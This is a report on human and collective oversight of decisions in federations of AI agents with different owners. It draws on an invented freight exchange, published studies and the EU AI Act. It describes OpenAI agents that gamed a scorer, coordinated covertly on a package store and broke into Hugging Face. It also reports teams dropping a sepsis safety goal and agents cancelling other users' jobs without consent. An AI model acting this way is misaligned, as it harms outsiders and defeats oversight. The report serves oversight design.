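# Oversight of system-wide decisions in federations of AI agents

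## What a federation of AI agents is and when a decision affects all of it

A federation of AI agents is a group of agents with different owners that work in a shared environment under common rules, with no single owner governing the whole. Most of their actions affect only the parties to one transaction. But some decisions change conditions for every member or for people outside the group, and many small actions sometimes add up to a change that large without anyone having decided on it. Overseeing these decisions and outcomes involves extra review, which goes beyond the routine checks on an agent because of what a decision could do to the whole system.

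An agent is an AI system that plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a browser or a booking program, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, identifies agents by this loop. In its account, a large language model does the planning, and a program around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds back the results. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves a step. Other software provides memory and access to particular tools. One design can run as many separate copies, so a company may have a hundred agents that all share the same design.

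An agent's owner is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that is accountable for it. Many technical papers use the term "principal" instead. A multi-agent system is any set of two or more agents in which one can affect another's actions or information. Two agents that read and write the same file form such a system even if they never exchange messages.

Common software standards for connecting agents assume a single owner. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a new standard, makes this point about two of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how an agent calls a tool, and Agent2Agent governs how one agent hands work to others under its authority. Neither fits a case in which two legal teams' agents draft a joint contract, or competing firms' agents negotiate over scarce supplies, because no owner can give orders to another owner's agent.

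### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as with an internal pipeline for insurance claims. It can change or stop any part of the system, and it trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept a framework that binds them all. Each organisation governs its own agents, and owners rely on the framework to trust one another. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure with no central authority. Distrust is therefore the sensible default, and participants adopt any common rules voluntarily.

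A system's tier depends on how its owner deploys it, regardless of what its agents can do. An owner can misjudge the tier. For example, a company may build a service agent for human customers and think of it as a purely internal system. Once a customer sends their own agent, the system contains an agent that the company does not govern.

The framework in the middle tier has two parts, an agreement and an infrastructure. The agreement is a contract between the owners that covers their obligations, conditions on how they configure their agents, a way of settling disputes, and who bears which losses. The infrastructure is the medium through which the agents interact, including message formats and protocols, and the technical systems built on it. These systems may include shared identity records, reputation scores and population-level monitoring, which takes measurements across all agents in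 the federation and is meant to show patterns that no single owner can see. The infrastructure can reject a message that lacks a delivery date, but it cannot check whether two companies mean the same thing by "delivery", so the agreement has to define the term.

Reid and colleagues compare a federation to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a shared framework. Federations vary in who writes the rules (the participants or a mediator, such as a marketplace operator) and in how far the members' interests coincide. For example, banks that pool fraud patterns want the same result, while sellers whose agents compete on price want different ones. Members can also be teams inside one business, since teams can have their own authority and aims.

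Full federations of agents are still uncommon. When the Gradient Institute consulted industry in mid-2026, it found that organisations rarely set out to make agents coordinate with one another. In several of the closest examples, an agent deals with a person instead of another agent. HappyRobot, for instance, supplies agents that negotiate rates for freight operators, mostly with people who represent the carriers.

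### An invented example: the freight exchange

Suppose that five companies with goods to move run a freight exchange together. The exchange is invented. Between them the companies have 400 agents, which compare prices, choose carriers and book transport. The carriers are trucking and shipping firms that sell to the members without being members themselves. Every agent relies on one shared routing service, which takes an origin, a destination and a deadline and returns a route. Three things happen on the exchange:

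- (a) One agent rewrites the routing rule for everyone.
- (b) The members vote to adopt a new payment provider.
- (c) Hundreds of agents switch to the same carrier within minutes.

Parts of the invented exchange already exist. In November 2026 the freight company Flexport opened its platform to its clients' agents, which can search rates, track shipments and book at a negotiated price, as Newsroom America reported in *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026). That platform has one operator, whereas five companies jointly control the invented exchange and none of them can instruct the others' agents.

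### Reach, reversibility and who bears the harm

A decision or outcome has system-wide impact when it affects most members of the federation, or affects outsiders through it, rather than only the parties to one transaction. Size alone does not determine this. A contract between two members of the exchange could bankrupt one of them without affecting the other three, while a one-line change to the routing rule alters every shipment.

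An impact's reach determines whether it is system-wide, but its severity depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse it. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable expense or effort. Such actions are more common in federations because an organisation that makes a commitment to another, or sends it data, cannot undo that step alone. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. The other organisation may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors, and any remedy then requires negotiation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all far slower than the agents. An action can also be only partly reversible. For example, the exchange can restore its old routing rule in seconds, but trucks that left under the new rule are already on the road.

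It also matters who bears the harm. Members have signed the agreement and can use its dispute procedure. Outsiders usually have neither protection, and their interests can conflict with those of the members. When pricing agents settle on high prices, for example, their owners gain at consumers' expense. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "permeability" for how much events inside a market of agents can influence the economy outside it, and vice versa. It cites the flash crash of 2010 as a warning. Automated trading contributed to that sudden collapse on US stock markets, which temporarily erased about $1 trillion in share value, according to Reid and colleagues. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a comparable crash among agents could spread to the wider economy if the boundary is permeable enough.

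### Three routes to system-wide impact

The simplest route is for one agent to change something on which all members depend, as in case (a). The agent has an owner, and its action and the time of that action can be identified. The change affects the other agents because they rely on the same service, even if they do not know about it and have no dealings with the agent responsible.

The members can also decide jointly, as in case (b). This too produces a decision that someone can read and date, but it has no single author. The owners may vote themselves or let their agents vote. If the agents vote, their agreement may be weaker evidence that they are right than it looks. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

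In case (c), nobody decides for the group. Each agent books the carrier that suits its owner, and the harm comes from their combined effect. Reid and colleagues describe how this could happen in a market such as energy retail, where many consumers' agents choose among a few sellers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. The surge leads that seller to raise its price, so the agents move together to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. The same kind of harm can occur without a market. For example, several agents might share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. If each uses as much as its task requires, the allowance could run out by noon, and all of them would stall.

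Joint decisions and acts that add up are both collective action, meaning an outcome that several agents produce together, but only a joint decision involves something that could be called the group's choice. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Agents may form a "group agent", comparable to a corporation, which acts as a coherent entity and may have aims distinct from those of its parts. Or they may interact as traders do in a financial market, where price signals combine individual decisions into a result. A joint decision can also lead to acts that add up. If the new routing rule in case (a) favours one port, hundreds of agents will crowd into it.

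How readily do language-model agents crowd together without any instruction to do so? Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied this with the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players choose side A or B at the same moment and the less crowded side wins. Their model of the game has two kinds of player. Weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon$. Stronger agents spot the lean and play the opposite side with probability $q$. On average a weaker agent pulls the total towards the favoured side by $2\epsilon$, and a stronger agent pulls it the other way by $2q - 1$. The pulls cancel when the stronger agents' share of the population reaches

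$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon + 2q - 1}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, the threshold is one quarter. Above it, the stronger agents lose because the side they choose becomes the crowded one. This assumes that each of them keeps to its rule without accounting for the others following it too.

Chong and colleagues then ran a small pilot with 11 agents, using only one pair of Gemini models, one stronger than the other. One strong agent among ten weaker ones had a small and noisy advantage. Two or three strong agents had none, and six did worse than the weaker agents. This reversal also appeared in a control where the shared rule did not depend on the crowd, so the pilot is better evidence that copies of one model act alike than that they reason cleverly about the crowd. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, and few choices in the logs followed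 the number.

Larger experiments have produced conflicting results on herding. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see running totals of earlier recommendations, some songs became runaway favourites, and popularity depended less and less on a song's own appeal. The agents were generally far more prone to this than people, and their cascades corrected themselves less well. By contrast, the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analyst ratings they were shown. Nobody has yet tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. Case (c) is therefore plausible,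 but its frequency is unknown and probably depends a good deal on whether the agents share a model and what they can see of one another.

### Before, during and after

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into specification, action and inspection, and people can oversee the agent at each stage. Before the agent starts, its owner sets rules and limits and specifies when it must hand a matter to a person. While the agent works, someone can watch and intervene. Afterwards, the owner reads the logs and the agent's recorded justifications and revises the rules for the next run. Software developers already oversee coding agents at all three stages. In the study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers restricted agents in advance, drafted plans with them, monitored them live and reviewed their output.

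*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists sending emails to third parties, executing payments and altering live databases among the actions that later review cannot undo. Where the remaining risk is unacceptable, it calls for a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt. Other work can continue during the pause, because software can trace which planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and suspend only those. The software can then check the suspended steps against current data before they go ahead.

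The freight exchange's members have different chances to intervene in the three cases. They can require approval before any agent edits the routing rule, try a new rule on a few shipments, and restore the old one if it works badly. They have ample time, perhaps weeks, before the vote on a payment provider. The rush to one carrier involves no proposal they could examine, so any safeguard set in advance has to be a general rule, and they have only minutes to step in. During that time, each company may see only its own agents making ordinary bookings.

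It is also unclear who should oversee a federation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Where agents work across organisational boundaries, it makes the operator of the layer that coordinates them responsible for coherent oversight. A federation may have no such operator, or its operator may be able to see the traffic but have no authority over the members. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, oversight methods designed for individual agents may not work for collusion and cascading failures, which are properties of whole populations of agents.

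This raises three questions for the five companies. Which of the many decisions on the exchange should get extra review? Who should review them, and can those reviewers, human or AI, judge what they are shown? And how must oversight change when it applies to a collective, where the result can be harmful even if every agent did what its owner asked?

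## The case for overseeing each agent separately, and what it misses

One could argue that the five companies' exchange needs no special tier of review, because each company already governs its own agents. If each does this well, and none of the 400 agents has the authority to affect much beyond its own task, few decisions will have system-wide impact. On this view, case (a) is a mistake in granting permissions. A booking agent doesn't need the power to rewrite everyone's routing rule, so the companies can remove that power instead of reviewing how the agent uses it.

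### Liability, knowledge and prevention

An agent cannot pay damages or lose its job, so any penalty has to fall on its owner. Reid and colleagues therefore advise giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identity tied to a named owner, and its own credentials instead of a shared account. An investigator can then trace an action to the copy that took it, and from there to the owner who must pay. An owner that expects to pay has a reason to set limits carefully, but a second reviewer could weaken that reason. If a panel of the federation approved a booking that went wrong, the owner could argue that the panel shares the blame.

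Owners also know more about their agents than outsiders do, because they can read the agents' instructions, configuration and recorded reasoning, and can test the agents on the work they will do. Other members normally see only the messages and bookings the agents produce. Owners may have good reasons to keep the rest private, since a company's instructions to its agent could include the highest price the company is willing to pay. An outside reviewer would have to judge decisions without such information or persuade competitors to hand it over.

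The most practical argument for this view is that narrow permissions prevent harm that a reviewer might miss. In the Gradient Institute's consultations, organisations that let agents deal with the public accepted less flexibility and gave them narrow jobs, such as extracting facts from submitted documents or answering queries from an approved handbook. Improving individual agents also helps the agents that depend on them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of agents working in a chain, where one planned, the next carried out the plan and the last criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

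### How an owner limits what its agents can do

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, and authority can leak along the way. In a failure that security engineers call the "confused deputy", an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies. Language models are especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question whether the sender of an instruction had the authority to give it. The remedy is to narrow authority at each delegation. If $P_0$ is the set of actions that an owner permits its first agent, and $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on are the permissions of the agents further down the chain, the system enforces

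$$P_0 \supseteq P_1 \supseteq P_2 \supseteq \cdots$$

so that no agent can pass on more than it has, and each should pass on only what the next task requires.

Suppose a company on the freight exchange lets an agent compare prices and book trucks for up to $5,000. The agent can delegate the price comparison to a helper, but the helper receives permission only to read prices. If a message from a carrier tricks the helper into attempting a booking, the attempt fails. When the company shuts down the first agent, the helper should also shut down, because it could otherwise keep running with nobody in charge.

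Permissions can also go out of date, so the system should check an agent's authority again right before each important action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handover. If the owner withdraws a permission during a task, the system has to interrupt the agent.

Restricting an agent's tools limits the damage when it follows a bad instruction. An owner can list the services its agent may contact and block all others. The owner can also have one agent read messages from outsiders and give it no power to do anything else, so that it cannot carry out an instruction hidden in a message. Agents can handle placeholders instead of confidential data, and a separate program can fill in the real values only for recipients who may see them.

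Other designs are meant to keep errors reversible, on the assumption that some will get through. Within one company, software can save the state of a long task at intervals and return to the last good version. Between companies, the parties have to agree in advance on a delay, such as a clearance period between the agents' agreement and the final transaction, during which either owner can step in. The marketplace can also require both agents to restate the terms in a fixed format before a deal becomes binding, so the owners can check them. These measures belong to the shared framework, so even a federation that leaves oversight to each owner needs its members to agree on some common safeguards.

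### A purchase above the limit

Reid and colleagues illustrate repeated authorisation with a hypothetical purchase. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware and sends it to negotiate with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Meanwhile, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access management system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

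Suppose the price was $14,000. The agent compared it with the $20,000 it had on record and went ahead. A fresh check at that moment would have returned $10,000 and stopped the purchase. Without that check, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

The example favours individual oversight because the fault was in the buyer's software, the buyer could have fixed it alone, and no panel of reviewers would have known about the corrected limit. A clearance period would have given the company another chance to notice.

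However, the repaired check determines only whether this agent may make this purchase. Its result would be the same even if 300 other agents were buying the same hardware in the same minute.

### Patterns that no owner can see

The rush to one carrier in case (c) can happen even if every booking is within its agent's limits. Reid and colleagues use the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for an owner's inability to see such a pattern. Better record-keeping by each owner does not close this gap, because the pattern is visible only when someone combines the records.

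*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 50 GPT agents received a tip about which road to take. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. An owner who examined one agent would have seen a sensible response to a warning about crowds, and only a count of the vehicles on each road would have revealed the mistake. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road, so the severity depends on the model.

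Permissions that are harmless individually can also combine into a power that nobody granted. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery system in which planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles and repair agents fix broken communications. A supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Over time, the checkers learn to keep verified routes for reuse. When the supervisor later closes a region, a checker sends a stored route over a repaired link to a dispatcher, and vehicles enter the region even though every agent has passed its own permission check.

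Han and Boyle express the loss of control formally. Let $h$ be the system's history so far and $J$ a possible intervention, such as withholding routes. The intervention still works if

$$\mathrm{Risk}_h(J) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Service}_h(J) \ge u,$$

where the risk is the worst-case probability of the forbidden effect, the service is the useful work that continues, and $\epsilon$ and $u$ are limits set in advance. The supervisor keeps control as long as at least one authorised intervention meets both conditions. Withholding routes met them at first and stopped doing so once the checkers stored routes, though the supervisor could still operate it as before.

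Han and Boyle propose adding a gate at the point of dispatch that lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorisation for its region. This is a form of repeated authorisation, so the example partly supports the case for permissions. But knowing where to put the gate before anyone has found a way around the old restriction requires a view of the whole system. Han and Boyle also point out that when the agents belong to several organisations, no administrator controls every copy of a route or every channel for acting on it. They ran no experiment, so it is unknown how often permissions combine in this way.

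Liability is also weaker against such patterns, because the agents' owners sometimes profit from them and then have little reason to look for a problem. Pricing agents, for example, can settle on high prices without exchanging a message, as each learns that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those programs were not language models, but they show that the effect does not require communication.

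Even a thorough investigator may find no one to hold responsible for a harm. Reid and colleagues describe cases of "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm, and only the participating agents as a group can be called its cause. If no single agent could have prevented the outcome by its own choices, there is a responsibility gap, and making each owner liable for its own agents' faults does not settle who should pay.

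### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned all the agents and meant each to work in isolation, so they were not a federation. The incident is still a hard case for overseeing each agent separately, because OpenAI had authority over the whole group, which no member of a federation would have.

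The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents. Those agents made errors, so some details are uncertain.

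OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity in a shared store of software packages, and began using it as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Their main goal was to fool the program that would score their work, and they sought information about it at Hugging Face. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already used the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part.

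The agents developed conventions for working together. An agent could use "hold" to ask others to leave a shared resource alone, or "veto" to block a plan that another agent had announced. METR also lists "stop" among these conventions. The conventions worked unevenly. In one case, an agent found that a shared file had vanished and that the agent in charge of it was not responding. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the agent in charge later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier proposal before going ahead. Other agents ignored holds.

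In one case, an agent that had gained the means to send email asked on the message board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. The email would have requested access, not warned anyone about the attack. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans to misconduct, and none of these agents did so. Some reasoned that it was not their task or saw no easy way to report, while others raised their concerns on the message board instead.

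OpenAI had deliberately turned off its cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, for the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that model, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model. METR thought that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, although its agreement with OpenAI did not cover assessing safeguards. OpenAI also did not check the agents' transcripts for signs of cheating, although the agents believed that a model would do so before scoring them.

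A defender of individual oversight can fairly call this a failure of permissions, since proper isolation would have prevented the agents from forming a group. But OpenAI had intended to isolate them, and the gap was in an ordinary service that nobody had designed for messaging. OpenAI's first security investigation began because the agents' combined traffic had overloaded the package store and caused an outage earlier in July, not because of a review of any single agent. In response, OpenAI also paused a number of tests and wiped the store. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were leaving messages again by the next day.

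The group also changed what its members did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to try out ideas for the rest. One noted that the attack was outside its task and continued anyway, partly because "peers" were doing it. Testing that agent alone would not have revealed the group's influence. The investigators could collect nearly all the relevant transcripts from one company, but in a federation each owner would hold a part of them.

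### Shared goals and diffused responsibility

The Hugging Face case involved deliberate cheating, but in two sets of experiments on ordinary work, groups of agents still did worse than a single agent.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The goals conflicted by design, and the experiment measured which one the agents favoured. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant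 treating at least 27. At $4,000 each, those treatments alone brought the average cost to $1,080 per patient.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles that was meant to avoid misinformation and attract views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, about 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

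The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers kept to their assigned parts, so teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to repair it when they did. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After adjusting for testing, discovery and repair, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained the gap there less clearly.

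Two changes helped. In one, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to alter any part of it. This raised the average sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification and gave it to everyone before dividing up the work. This added 15 points. It seems to have made the agents' separate choices more cautious, but it did not make them test more or find more problems. The two changes together added 32 points and worked most reliably, although for one model they only partly closed the gap in the news task. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help.

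These teams shared an owner and a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to a federation by giving each user a separate agent. It compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings where users' requests competed for a limited resource. The study used up to five models from three developers. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could exchange messages.

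| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one per user | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for a software release (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent clinic bookings (% successful) | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

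The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Among the personal assistants, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the final order, but in roughly half of the cases that agent ordered before receiving it.

The computing tools let any agent cancel or shrink another user's jobs, and agents from two developers did so without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Tighter permissions would have protected users from one another, but the system would still have needed another way to decide whose jobs mattered most.

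Competing companies are unlikely to entrust all their confidential instructions to one agent, so the single agent in this comparison is better treated as a benchmark for what the group could have achieved than as a design for a federation.

### Would better agents close the gap?

The natural reply is that these failures reflect immature models. On this view, if developers trained each agent to consider how its actions affect others, the agents would behave well as a group too.

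Greater general ability does not seem to be enough to close the gap. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the most capable model had both the largest gap and the smallest, depending on the task. In one version of the sepsis task, each programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the entire program and should fix any problem it saw. This did not close the gap either, but giving that duty to one named agent usually did.

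The clinic experiment is the best support for the reply. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information that arrived through other callers and to complete the booking before ending the call. Without anyone supervising the group, success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, both well above the single agent. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents without a leader also did better than the single agent when they knew the release manager's order of priorities.

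But similar instructions did less for the personal assistants. House rules against overriding others and ordering too early improved the Claude teams' results but still left them well behind the single agent. Changing the platform to block an order until the agent placing it had read its waiting messages helped more. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% when rerun without changes.

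Both studies tested better instructions and better organisation without retraining any model, so training designed for groups might achieve more. In the clinic study, though, the researchers wrote instructions to address the group's failures, and every agent received the same ones. In a federation, someone would first have to notice a failure involving agents with different owners, and then all the owners would have to adopt the remedy. That is already a form of common oversight, even if each agent then works without a supervisor.

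Where members' interests conflict, it is also unclear what would make an agent better, because an agent that serves its owner more skilfully may take more of a shared resource. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models drew on renewable resources such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. An owner can tell its agents to hold back, but competitors' agents may then take what they leave. Reid and colleagues therefore conclude that voluntary restraint will not protect a shared resource and that the federation's framework has to enforce the limits.

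## The case for human approval of high-impact decisions

If the shared framework has to enforce limits that no single owner can enforce, someone must have the authority to change those limits. Supporters of human approval argue that a person with that authority should approve every decision with system-wide impact before it takes effect. Agents could still find problems, draft proposals and carry out the approved ones.

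Supporters of human approval base their argument partly on legitimacy. The five companies on the freight exchange authorized their agents to book transport, not to write rules for one another. An agent that rewrites the routing rule imposes terms on four companies that never accepted them. A human approver can hold office under the members' agreement, and the members can appoint, question and replace that person. Approval also improves accountability. An owner becomes liable only after harm occurs, whereas an approver has to give reasons beforehand, and a record shows what the approver knew. Finally, some actions are irreversible. Compensation cannot undo a data leak and may never reach the outsiders who were harmed, so refusing the action in advance may be the only protection.

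These grounds require different things from the approver. Consent can be valid even when it is unwise, just as a contract can bind a company whose director misread it. But preventing irreversible harm requires someone who can recognise a bad proposal. Evidence that people miss errors therefore weakens the argument from irreversibility much more than the argument from legitimacy. Approval of any kind also requires a proposal to examine, and there is none in case (c), the rush to one carrier.

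### From pause to resumption

Suppose a furniture company's agent detects long delays at a northern port and proposes changing the routing rule to send every member's coastal shipments through a southern port instead.

The agent has to pause before a person can approve its decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes checkpoints at which a running application stops until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. The software around the agent should enforce the pause, because an agent left to decide when to ask might not ask. On the exchange, the routing service could reject any edit that arrives without an approval record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same principle to failures, so an action goes ahead only if every relevant control actively clears it.

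Next, software packages the request with its context. For the port change, this would include the old and new wording, the delay figures, the members and shipments affected, a test on past shipments and a plan for restoring the old rule. It should also show who delegated the task to whom. Tallam points out that ordinary access systems often keep only the most recent caller in this chain. With the full chain, the approver can see whether a person at the furniture company asked for the change or a helper agent came up with it. The figures should come from the routing service where possible, since the agent seeking approval has an interest in how the request reads.

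The request then goes to a person with authority over the change. The members' agreement has to name that person and a deputy, or the request could go unread while the person is away.

Besides approving or rejecting a decision, the approver can limit, change or delay it. Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause it, escalate to a person, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer the action until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has done. An approver could use several of these here, for example by allowing the southern port only for furniture and only for one week.

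Before work resumes, the software checks that the approval has not expired and that it covers the exact text of the new rule, so the agent cannot obtain approval for one version and publish another. It also confirms that the agent still has its owner's permission and that the northern port is still congested. It then applies the rule and records the decision.

Both designs are at an early stage. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of selected mechanisms, and Tallam tested the component that decides on permissions but not a full system with live agents. Their work is evidence that engineers can build a pause for human approval, but not that approvers will use it well.

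### Suspending only the steps that depend on the decision

To let unrelated work continue during the pause, the software can treat the agent's plan as a graph, in which an arrow runs from one step to another if the later step needs the earlier one's result. When step $h$ requires approval, the software suspends the set

$$S(h) = \{h\} \cup \{v : \text{a path of arrows leads from } h \text{ to } v\}.$$

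To find this set, it starts at $h$, follows every arrow, and continues from each step it reaches until there are no new ones. The furniture company's agent might have this plan:

| Step | Needs | Status during the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure delays at both ports | – | Finished |
| 2. Draft the new rule | 1 | Finished |
| 3. Publish the new rule | 2 | Waits for approval |
| 4. Rebook next week's sofas under the new rule | 3 | Waits for step 3 |
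| 5. Send new arrival times to warehouses | 4 | Waits for step 4 |
| 6. Pay last week's carriers | – | Continues |
| 7. Compare prices for an inland delivery | – | Continues |

Here $S(3)$ contains steps 3, 4 and 5. If approval comes three hours later, the software looks up current prices before the agent rebooks the sofas. If the approver refuses, the agent drops steps 4 and 5 and plans again. The other 399 agents keep using the old rule throughout.

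The method fails when an arrow is missing. If the inland delivery in step 7 starts at the northern port, the agent may be comparing prices for a trip that will never happen. That is harmless, but paying for the trip would not be, so it makes sense to hold irreversible steps whenever it is unclear whether they depend on another step.

Dependencies between companies are harder to trace. Another member's agent might learn of the proposal and reserve storage at the southern port. The furniture company's software would have no record of the reservation and could not suspend it.

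### Who should approve a new routing rule

Now suppose that one of the five members imports fruit, and that the southern port has little cold storage.

The furniture company owns the acting agent, so it could approve the change fastest. It knows what it told its agent to do and can check whether the agent understood. But it gains from the change and may know nothing about fruit. Its approval establishes only that one member wants the new rule, which is enough for a decision about its own shipments but not for case (a), because the company has no authority over the other four members.

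If the owners of all affected members had to approve, the fruit importer could block the change or ask for an exception. This gives the strongest form of consent and brings in knowledge the proposer lacks, but waiting for every owner is slow. If each of the five owners independently has a 90% chance of approving a good proposal within a day, the chance all five do so is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. A single member could also withhold consent to extract a concession on something else. Majority voting would reduce both problems, but then three companies could shift burdens onto the other two.

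A standing panel is a small group that the members appoint in advance. It can meet at short notice and learns from earlier requests, so it may already know about the cold storage. Its authority comes from the members' agreement, so the fruit importer has consented to the procedure even if it dislikes the result. Panelists may favour their employers or defer to the largest company, so anyone whose employer has a special stake in a proposal should step aside.

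The last option is to require two people to agree. If each has a 30% chance of missing a harmful change, and their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If the second person trusts the first one's signature, the figure stays close to 30%. Two managers at the furniture company would probably both know little about cold storage. Two people from companies with different cargo would be better, provided each examines the request before seeing the other's answer.

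For case (a), the members could combine these arrangements. The furniture company would sponsor the request, two panel members from other companies would approve a one-week trial, and all five owners would decide whether to make the rule permanent. The slowest procedure would then apply only to the decision that binds everyone for longest. No experiment seems to have compared such arrangements for agents with several owners, so the members would have to choose by reasoning about incentives. All of these arrangements also leave out the carriers and the people near the southern port, unless the members give outsiders a seat.

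### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the providers that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Some are built into the system, and others are for the organisation that uses it, the deployer, to put in place.

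The people in charge of oversight must, as appropriate, be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

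Article 14 generally requires that people have the means to intervene, but not that they approve every important action in advance.

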